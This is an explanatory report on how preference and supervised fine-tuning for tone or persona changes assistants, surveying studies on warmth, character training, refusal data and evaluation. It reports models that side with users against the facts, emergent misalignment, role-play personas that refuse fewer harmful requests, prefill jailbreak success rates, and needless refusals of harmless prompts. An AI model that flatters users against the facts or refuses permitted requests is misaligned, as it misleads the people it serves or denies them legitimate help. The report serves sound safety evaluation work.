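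A deployer that tests for flattery can run into the same confusion. *FIGS* (2026) built two replies to each of 50 prompts, many of them about personal conflicts. Both replies had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other sided with the user. An existing measure of flattery, from the ELEPHANT benchmark, flagged all of the honest replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The judge that *FIGS* proposes also flagged 96% of the flattering replies, but none of the honest ones. A warm assistant would score about as badly on the older measure whether or not it was honest.

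### Warmth training by SFT

The best-known study of this problem, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), used SFT. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five assistants, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

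On average, the warm models' error rate on the plain questions was 7.43 percentage points higher. The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points. The gap widened when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
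| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the assistants on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

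The rewriting instructions suggest how a change of voice could have affected honesty. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), shows that GPT-4o was told to preserve every fact but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, one of the resulting models said it was glad the user had asked and that many such foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model trained on warm language may also learn to avoid contradicting users.

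### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the earlier study lacked a control trained on the same conversations with their original wording. They built this control from 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, trained three models of about 8 billion weights with SFT, and found losses at least as large as those after warm rewriting. Llama's score on common falsehoods, for example, fell from 74% to 65% with both the original and the warm wording.

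In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 prompts on the same subjects as their tests. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once with uniform warmth and once in a tone suited to the subject, such as a firm tone for prompts that invite flattery. The table shows scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

| MASK honesty score (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
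|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| Conversations, original wording | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| Conversations, warm wording | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| Matched prompts, suited tone | 42 | 51 | 62 |
| Matched prompts, warm tone | 27 | 22 | 55 |

Warm wording was no worse for honesty than the original wording on the conversations, but on the matched prompts it scored 7 to 29 points lower than the suited tone in all three models. The study's title is therefore too favorable to warmth. The answers may have differed in content as well as tone, since a firm answer to someone seeking praise is likely to disagree more, but a deployer's brand-voice data can easily have the same flaw. MASK also has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

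The new control doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy. GPT-4o's rewriting may have made the replies better training data than ChatGPT's original wording, or the explanation may be that Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. Their flattery test was inconclusive for Llama, which gave the non-flattering answer only 3.7% of the time before any training and so had little room to get worse.

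Neither group tried DPO. Shi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning once, on one model, with a reward for empathy. It slightly increased flattery and reduced factual recall and honesty. A DPO version of the warmth experiment could use each warm rewrite as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. The training signal on facts that appear in both replies should partly cancel, which might protect accuracy better than SFT does. But if a rewrite softens a correction, DPO would directly train the model to prefer the softer version.

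### Labels that reward agreement

The people who label pairs can introduce the same flaw even if nobody is aiming for warmth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines how human feedback contributes to sycophancy. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarizes its findings, reporting that five leading assistants of the time were all sycophantic and that people's recorded preferences tended to favour replies that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

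*Semantic Reward Collapse* proposes that labels mix two complaints, that a reply is wrong and that it is socially uncomfortable. A rater who dislikes the plain "no" about the trainers records only that the other reply is better, so the label doesn't show which complaint the rater had. This mechanism is not an experimental result, but it describes the trainers pair well.

Later work on RLHF hasn't settled how a slight bias in labels becomes a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF, and that it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimization or the interaction between them. DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits the same labels, and it can exaggerate a slight preference for agreement or against hedging more than SFT does.

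### Characters installed with DPO

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed public experiment on training a persona with DPO. They gave three small assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas each, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. For each persona, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to bring humour to serious subjects.

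Maiya and colleagues gave the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it answer a set of prompts in character. These answers became the preferred replies, and the small assistant's ordinary answers became the rejected ones. DPO therefore made the old persona less likely as well as making the new one more likely. The researchers set β to 0.1 and added an SFT term and a further penalty on distance from the reference model, so their method differed from the plain DPO that a deployer might run. They then had each model generate 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on both with SFT.

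They tested how firmly the personas held by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then had a classifier identify the persona from each reply. Models given the persona only through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. The DPO models stayed in character better on average, and those that also went through the SFT stage did better still.

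In a harder test, the original assistant gave the first reply, the user asked for more, and the trained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

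After DPO alone, one reply in the old voice was often enough to bring the old persona back, so DPO had made that persona less likely without erasing it. The SFT stage made the new persona much firmer, but this doesn't mean that SFT is the stronger method, because the extra transcripts included ten-turn conversations, which may have helped in a multi-turn test. A fair comparison would need a run with SFT on the preferred replies alone, which Maiya and colleagues don't report.

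Maiya and colleagues also had the models choose between two traits at a time, drawn from a list of about 150, and inferred each choice from the model's reply. Training made the desired traits more common and opposite ones less common, even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour. The three assistants originally ranked the traits quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona the correlation was 0.87, so much of what had distinguished their original characters was gone. The trained models had gone through both stages, so DPO may be responsible for only part of the change.

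Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduced ability, but their own TruthfulQA scores don't clearly show that persona training preserved honesty.

| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Original | "Flourishing" (candid and ethical) | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

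Qwen lost about 7 points with either of the benign personas, several times the standard error of 1.2, even though the "flourishing" constitution includes telling hard truths. Gemma improved slightly, so the effect isn't general. Qwen's score on an unrelated common-sense test rose by about 10 points after the same training, which suggests that its multiple-choice scores may change for reasons other than knowledge or honesty. The drop for the misaligned persona is less surprising, because many of its preferred replies were subtly wrong on purpose.

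Maiya and colleagues also give an example of a model changing its voice but still refusing. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one line. The caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions also refused, each in its own voice. This is only one prompt, and the study didn't count refusals before and after training.

A persona may also weaken outside ordinary chat. In *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a small test posted on the forum LessWrong, models trained with DPO and then SFT acted as agents handling email. The persona remained detectable in most cases, but the score dropped by at least 30 points in every comparison. Scout's voice might fade when a shop connects the assistant to its email system, and the shop should check whether the trained values fade too.

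### DPO and SFT on persona data

Direct comparisons mostly find that DPO produces a more pronounced personality than SFT. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) trained models to show traits such as extraversion, then used a classifier to detect those traits in the models' replies to unfamiliar social situations. The models trained with DPO expressed the traits more fully, while those trained with SFT did about as well as models that were only prompted.

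DPO did better than SFT in two studies of personalization, in which a model adapts to each user's tastes. *GRAVITY* (2025) compared DPO with SFT built from the preferred answers of the same pairs, using GPT-4o as judge. But the SFT examples were statements that a certain user would most likely choose a certain answer, so the two methods were trained on data in different forms. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) tested how well each method tailored replies to a described persona. Fitting a reply to the user is a different skill from keeping one character with everybody, and a model that is good at fitting replies to users could be more inclined to flatter.

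Differences in training format can make comparisons between SFT and DPO misleading. In the experiments reported in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), the SFT models were trained on chat messages with a system instruction, while the DPO models were trained on flat prompts, each with two answers. If one method looks better in a chat test, the format may be part of the reason.

DPO may add little after SFT. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) evaluated models trained on data that teams had built from their own frameworks of values. On one team's prompts, the SFT model and the model with both SFT and DPO each beat the original model 64% to 2%. Compared with each other, the two trained models won 10% and 12% of the time, and most of the rest were ties. But a second team's model with both stages beat its SFT-only model 40% to 22% on other teams' prompts. Each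 comparison used only 50 to 100 prompts, so small gains could have gone unnoticed.

The content of the data can matter far more than the training method. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) measured Tulu 2, an open assistant, after each stage of training. Its agreeableness score changed by 22.9 points during SFT and by 0.6 during DPO on UltraFeedback. The SFT data contained far more examples of high agreeableness than of low, whereas UltraFeedback was almost evenly balanced. A deployer's brand-voice pairs are deliberately unbalanced, so the small change under DPO doesn't guarantee that the assistant's personality will stay the same. The small change helps explain why Lu and colleagues' persona and sycophancy tests after UltraFeedback training were inconclusive.

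### Role-play and refusals

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish persona training, in which the model remains an AI assistant with a different manner, from role-play, in which it takes on a particular character's identity. Refusals seem to depend on this difference. Their warm models refused about as many AdvBench requests as the originals.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, used SFT to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to role-play 95 separate characters. The average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, but the size of the drop depended on the character. The model playing Freddy Krueger, a murderer from horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one playing Gaston, a Disney villain, refused 44.7%. The models playing Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%.

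Refusals fell less in other assistants. Across ten of the characters and three sets of harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 95.1% to 73.0% in Llama, from 94.3% to 81.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.1% to 91.4% in Gemma-2-9B.

The training data differed in another way that may matter as much as identity. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled refusals as one of six equal categories of conversation, so their models saw refusals rewritten in a warm voice. A deployer's set of cheerful replies about boots and deliveries would normally contain no refusals. AdvBench is also a lenient test, and refusals fell least on it in Lu and colleagues' OLMo experiments.

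Even in the role-play data, style and harm were hard to separate. When Zhao and colleagues scored the examples to find those most likely to weaken safety, the ones they found for Gaston tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. A brand that wants an edgy or rebellious assistant therefore risks weakening refusals more than one that wants a kindly assistant. The study didn't include DPO, but pairs built like those of Maiya and colleagues would use the plain assistant's replies as the rejected ones. If any of those replies were refusals, DPO would directly lower their probability.

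### Narrow data and broad changes of character

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also gave hostile answers in ordinary conversation. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course, so the examples' apparent intent matters as well as their content.

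*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal representations that exist before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activations throughout training, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This suggests that narrow training can shift a model toward a persona it already has rather than create a new one.

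*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on data written in sycophantic or hallucinating characters as well as evil ones, and the behaviour spread to other subjects while general abilities stayed largely intact. Sycophancy is the most relevant of these for a deployer, because a few hundred replies that always side with the customer could look like good service. The undesirable trait was far more consistent in this training data than it would be in most brand-voice data, and the experiments don't show whether preference pairs would spread it more or less than SFT.

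A model that has learned a new character may still be able to play the old one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) separates two changes that can occur together. The assistant may move to a darker character while the model can still play all the others, or the model may lose some of its ability to keep characters distinct. The researchers test for the second change by having a model answer questionnaires as many different people and comparing the answers. A deployer that only checks whether Scout sounds right would miss both changes.

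Pairs that discourage refusals could affect character too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites work in which training a model not to refuse caused emergent misalignment and made its character incoherent, and character training reduced both problems. It also cites evidence that a small share of conflicting fine-tuning data can erase values that a developer taught earlier by training on documents. A deployer that wants a cheerful assistant with fewer needless refusals may combine pairs that teach tone and pairs that discourage refusals in one data set, and would then need to test the assistant's candour and refusals as well as its tone.

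## Training choices and tests that limit the losses

A deployer can limit unintended changes by choosing cautious training settings, adding preference pairs that protect the traits it wants to keep, and testing the assistant before and after training. Most evidence on these choices comes from studies that used DPO to make models refuse more, so it applies only indirectly to a deployer that trains for tone or brevity.

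### Beta

OpenAI accepts β values from 0 to 2 and describes higher ones as more conservative, meaning the trained model stays closer to its previous behaviour. Its sample code uses 0.1, and the platform picks the value by default.

A pair loses influence as its margin $m$ grows, and β sets how much the margin changes when the two answers' probabilities change. The table shows how much the ratio between those probabilities must grow before the pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

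| β | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion times |
| 0.3 | about 1,500 times |
| 0.5 | 81 times |
| 2 | 3 times |

With a high β, each pair therefore loses its influence on training much sooner. In the earlier example with three replies, result B had a lower DPO loss than result A even though the answer the deployer wanted had become half as likely. B has the lower loss at any β, but at result A the pair still has 89% of its starting weight when β is 0.1 and under 3% when β is 2. Training with the higher value is much more likely to stop near A.

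Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, compared β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 when training models to write less toxic text. They found the best compromise between safety and fluency at 0.3, which halved toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent. They trained only a short prefix of artificial tokens, so the best value for LoRA may be different.

No study appears to have varied β in training on ordinary product data and then counted refusals of harmful requests. A high β may protect these refusals by limiting how much the model changes overall, but the loss contains no term for requests outside the preference pairs. A high β also gives the deployer less of the change it wanted, and training longer to compensate may remove the protection.

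### Learning rate and number of steps

The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move, which affects the model's replies to every prompt. Lu and colleagues reduced the loss of refusals in their small models by lowering the learning rate. But if the rate is too low, the model learns nothing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes one DPO run in which 24 steps at a rate of 0.0000005 had no effect.

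In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that studied role-play) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests and tested them after each of ten passes through the data. Most of the gain in resistance to attacks came in the first pass. With more training, the models trained with DPO lost more general ability than those trained with methods based on SFT.

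Needless refusals didn't increase with further training, and often decreased. This may not hold for a deployer that trains only on preference pairs, because the researchers also used SFT on ordinary instructions and weighted that loss four times as heavily as the safety loss.

A deployer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and keep the earliest one that meets its product target. This requires more testing, but no extra training.

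### SFT before DPO

Several providers recommend SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. In the prefix experiments by Arif and colleagues, running SFT first prevented the loss of fluency that DPO alone caused. SFT alone left the text nearly as toxic as before. After SFT, the model still ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one only about half the time, and this rate did not improve until DPO.

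The SFT stage can itself remove safe behaviour, even if every training answer is safe. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, 2025) developed AIDSAFE, a method in which language models discuss a set of safety policies and write out reasoning along with each answer. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the resulting data, and separately with existing answers from public data sets. About half the prompts in each set were ordinary.

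| Version of Qwen | Safe replies to unsafe WildChat prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT on existing answers | 59.4% | 98.0% | 55.7% |
| SFT on AIDSAFE answers | 96.5% | 93.6% | 60.5% |

On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the model gave over a third fewer safe replies after SFT on existing answers. SFT on AIDSAFE answers avoided this drop but led to more needless refusals, and both versions lost general knowledge. A deployer that runs SFT first therefore needs to test the model before starting DPO.

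A deployer also has to choose a reference model for the DPO stage. Kumarage and colleagues used the model produced by SFT, and Arif and colleagues used the original model from before SFT. When the original model is the reference, pairs that SFT has already separated start with less weight, so DPO pushes less on what the model has already learned. Neither group compared the two options.

### Preferred answers from the model itself

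Training an assistant on answers it would already write should change it less, as Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest. However, if the preferred and rejected answers both come from the same model, they may be too similar to show what the deployer wants.

Kumarage and colleagues ran into this problem after AIDSAFE training. They had a tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct write several replies to each harmful prompt, and a judge model picked the best and worst, which followed the safety policies about equally well. DPO on these pairs raised the share of safe replies to 100%, but it cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 91.8% to 51.8%.

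The preferred replies were the model's normal ones. The rejected replies came from the same model with a misleading belief inserted into its input, to make the contrast between the two clearer. After DPO on these pairs, the model answered 80.7% of the harmless prompts.

Pairs of similar replies made refusals more common here but less common in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so a deployer can't predict the effect of such pairs or assume they are harmless. Razin and colleagues' filter removes such pairs, but it may discard most of a small data set.

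To change an assistant's voice, a deployer could have the original assistant rewrite its own answers in the brand's style and use the rewrites as the preferred answers. These would stay close to the model's usual content but differ clearly in tone. The deployer would still have to check that the rewriting hadn't softened any corrections, and any factual errors in the original answers would carry over.

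### Adding an SFT term to the loss

A deployer can also combine the two methods in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors making the preferred answer itself more likely. In the example with three replies, result B's DPO loss is 0.060 lower than result A's, but its SFT loss is 1.610 higher. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.04 therefore gives A the lower combined loss. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals in practice.

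Zhao, Cai and colleagues explain that plain DPO teaches refusals poorly because its push toward the preferred refusal weakens once the margin over the harmful reply is large, even if the refusal is still unlikely. When they gave the trained model the beginning of a harmful reply, it assigned the preferred refusal a lower probability than the original model had.

Their alternative, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), trains on the two answers separately:

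$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')\big] - \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is a refusal, $y_l$ is a harmful reply, and $x'$ is the request followed by the first few words of the harmful reply. The first term is SFT on the refusal, which teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. The second term makes the harmful reply less likely without weakening the first term as training proceeds.

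The table compares the methods on the same safety data. The attack column gives the success rate of attacks that write the start of the model's reply.

| Model and training | Attack success | XSTest prompts refused | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 54.7% | 40.9% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 7.1% | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 21.0% | 45.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, DOOR | 5.5% | 40.7% | 56.5% |
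| Gemma-2-2B, original | 34.6% | 42.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT | 1.0% | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, DPO | 6.0% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, DOOR | 0.9% | 40.7% | 50.4% |

DPO gave less protection than SFT in both models and led to more refusals on XSTest. The paper treats those refusals as needless, but the original models' refusal rates are suspiciously high, so the researchers may have included XSTest's unsafe prompts. If they did, some of the extra refusals were correct.

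For a deployer, the main drawback of an SFT term is that it makes everything in the preferred answer more likely, including any flaws, such as being too short or too agreeable.

### Refusal pairs mixed into the data

Deployers can train for some of the behaviour they want to keep by including pairs in which the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is harmful. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) studied how many such pairs it takes to make a finished assistant safer. Their data set, Egida, contains 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics, along with versions disguised by 18 jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards).

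Researchers trained Llama 3.1 assistants with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 assistants with 7 and 72 billion. The rejected answers were each assistant's own unsafe replies, and the preferred answers were safe replies from two other models. The attack success rate fell by 10–30% on topics and jailbreaks that the training data didn't include.

Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. The number of pairs mattered more than their variety. At cloud prices, the largest of the main training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

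The effect on harmless requests depended heavily on the model. With close to 4,000 pairs, Llama 70B refused over 20% of prompts in both the ordinary and hard sets of OR-Bench. With 50,000 examples, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the ordinary set and 70% of the hard set. Qwen 72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The researchers counted refusals by keyword, so these rates are approximate.

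Kumarage and colleagues measured a similar cost with DPO on their clearer pairs. The table shows Mistral-7B-Instruct at each stage.

| Test | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, BeaverTails | 76.00% | 96.00% | 97.04% |
| Safe replies, WildChat | 31.00% | 85.95% | 94.22% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 98.80% | 91.84% | 80.67% |

DPO raised safety by 8 points on WildChat but by only 1 point on BeaverTails. It lowered the score on harmless prompts by 11 points, after SFT had already lowered it by 7.

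The DPO loss suggests why refusal training can overshoot in an assistant that is already safe. If refusing and complying are modeled as two options with separate scores, and the model already refuses a request 95% of the time, each step of SFT on the refusal raises its score by only 0.05 times the learning rate, because there is little left to learn. DPO's initial update to the scores is the same size whether the model refuses 5% or 95% of the time, because its margin measures change from the reference model. The extra training toward refusal can then spread to harmless requests that resemble the harmful one.

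Training data that include both requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer can counter this, but findings differ on whether adding ordinary data helps. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed general preference pairs with their safety pairs in several proportions. Every mixture left the models less resistant to attacks, so they advise against mixing. But they measured only attack success in this test, so they would have missed any reduction in needless refusals.

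*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports both sides of the trade-off, though for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than DPO. The researchers kept the refusal examples the same and varied the share of ordinary data.

| Share of ordinary data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

These tests used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so a single reply changes the harmful-prompt figures by about 6 points and the harmless-prompt figures by about 3. The large drop in needless refusals between 10% and 40% is more credible than the differences among the last three rows.

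A deployer's product pairs are ordinary data, so any refusal pairs it adds will be mixed with ordinary data. It only has to decide how many to add. The figure of 2,000 comes from making assistants more resistant to jailbreaks, and keeping existing refusals may take fewer pairs. It would make sense to write the added refusals in the brand's voice, so that they don't teach a different tone from the rest of the data.

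### Honesty pairs

Preference pairs that favor justified doubt could protect hedging in the same way. A deployer could create them by ranking its assistant's replies as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did. They trained only on such pairs, so their results don't show how many a deployer would need to offset pairs that favor brevity or a brand voice. The deployer would also need questions with known answers, and its assistant might end up hedging more than it wants.

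Telling the model to admit uncertainty requires no training, but may not work. The Manacá researchers tried this on an unfinished version of their model with four factual questions. Its answers never expressed uncertainty, and it replaced each wrong answer with another wrong one. The model has only 1.7 billion weights and little factual knowledge, so a commercial assistant may respond better to the instruction.

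### Why training metrics mislead

DPO software usually reports the average margin and the "accuracy", which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Both can be high even when the assistant's replies haven't changed.

This happened in the Manacá attempt that used the model's own harmful replies as the rejected answers. The researchers trained the first-generation model for 153 steps with β = 0.1. The margin reached 1.03 and accuracy was close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Its behaviour didn't change even on four prompts from the training data. A result of 0 out of 16 is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

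The reported figures show how this is possible. The implied reward of the preferred refusals rose by 0.85, so at this β their log-probability rose by 8.5. The log-probability of the harmful replies fell by about 1.8. The table applies these changes to invented starting values.

| | Log-probability of the refusal | Log-probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −60 | −20 |
| After DPO | −51.5 | −21.8 |

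The refusal is about 4,900 times as likely as before, and the pair counts as correct. But the harmful reply is still about 8 trillion times as likely as the refusal.

The researchers add that training scores two fixed texts, whereas a generated reply depends on the first token the model chooses. If the refusal has 50 tokens and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes about 19% more likely. A 0.10% chance of opening with "Sorry" would then rise to only 0.12%, so the model would almost always start with something else and never reach the rest of the refusal.

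The metrics can also miss a large change. Lu and colleagues' OLMo model lost its refusals even though its accuracy on new preference pairs was only at chance. A deployer can check for likelihood displacement by tracking the log-probability of the preferred answers, but only generated replies show how the assistant behaves.

### A before-and-after test

The deployer should test the original assistant, the DPO version, and a control trained with SFT on the preferred answers, using the same prompts for all three. Each test should use the product's system prompt and chat format. When researchers tested the Manacá model with chat formats it hadn't trained on, its average confidence in its own words fell from 0.656 to 0.347 and its answers went off topic.

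| Trait | Prompts | Comparison between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests, each with a similarly worded harmless one | Share of each group refused |
| Calibration | Product questions with known answers | ECE and AUROC |
| Hedging | The same questions | Share of wrong and of right answers with a hedge |
| Persona | Questions about identity and values in several wordings, and customers who are wrong | Consistency and candour, scored separately from tone |
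| Product goal | Ordinary customer questions | Tone, length or needless refusals |

For the control, the deployer trains the original assistant on only the prompts and preferred answers used for DPO. It then compares the control with the DPO version at points where both have improved equally on the product goal. If both have lost the same refusals or hedges, the preferred answers are the most likely cause. If only the DPO version has lost them, the cause is more likely to be the rejected answers or the DPO settings.

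Deployers should measure hedging separately from accuracy, because a model can hedge fewer of its wrong answers while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the original assistant gets 100 of 400 questions wrong, and hedges 40 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. After brevity training, it still gets 100 wrong but hedges only 10 of those and 8 of the right ones. Customers now get a warning with 10% of its errors instead of 40%. If the two versions get different questions wrong, the deployer should also compare hedging on the questions that both get wrong.

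Some persona and refusal tests should use long conversations. OpenAI's DPO trains only on single-turn examples, so these tests show whether the changes hold in conversations that the training pairs don't cover. When Zhao, Cai and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B over several turns, they succeeded 52.1% of the time both before and after DPO, though the same training greatly reduced the success of other attacks.

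Small test sets can make a real loss look like chance. A model that refuses 15 of 16 harmful prompts could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The Manacá researchers tested their final model on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. The model refused 97.2% of the harmful ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.1% to 98.7%.

They compare models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models behave differently. For example, an assistant might refuse 207 of 218 harmful prompts before training and 196 afterwards, having stopped refusing 14 and started refusing 3 others. If training had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

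Models with equal refusal totals can also refuse different prompts. The final Manacá model and a competitor each refused 17 of the 184 harmless prompts, but none of the same ones. A deployer should therefore read the replies that changed as well as count them.

Reading replies also catches scoring errors. A phrase search flagged six of the Manacá model's replies to harmful prompts as non-refusals, but a manual check found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. In a separate test, the judge model refused to score two of six safety prompts for every model, and the averages omitted them without any indication. A deployer that uses a judge model should report how many replies the judge refused to score.

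Testing may take longer than training. In the Egida study, 270 DPO runs took about 45 hours (roughly ten minutes each), while 1,048 safety evaluations took about 1,029 hours (roughly an hour each). The SFT control therefore adds little to the time needed for the tests.

### OpenAI's safety checks

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 content categories before allowing its deployment. There are two categories each for hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data, and one each for policy-violating advice, illicit acts, propaganda, violence and threatening harassment. If too many of a model's test replies fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which pass thresholds it missed.

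These checks could catch an assistant that has become seriously unsafe, but one that has lost some refusals could still pass, because OpenAI compares the results with fixed thresholds. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or mention comparing the model before and after training, so a customer can't tell how much safety a model can lose before OpenAI blocks it.

None of the categories measures over-refusal, calibration, hedging or persona. An assistant could pass even if it stated the wrong bank fee with complete confidence, recommended canvas trainers for an icy ridge, or refused every question about kitchen knives. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.
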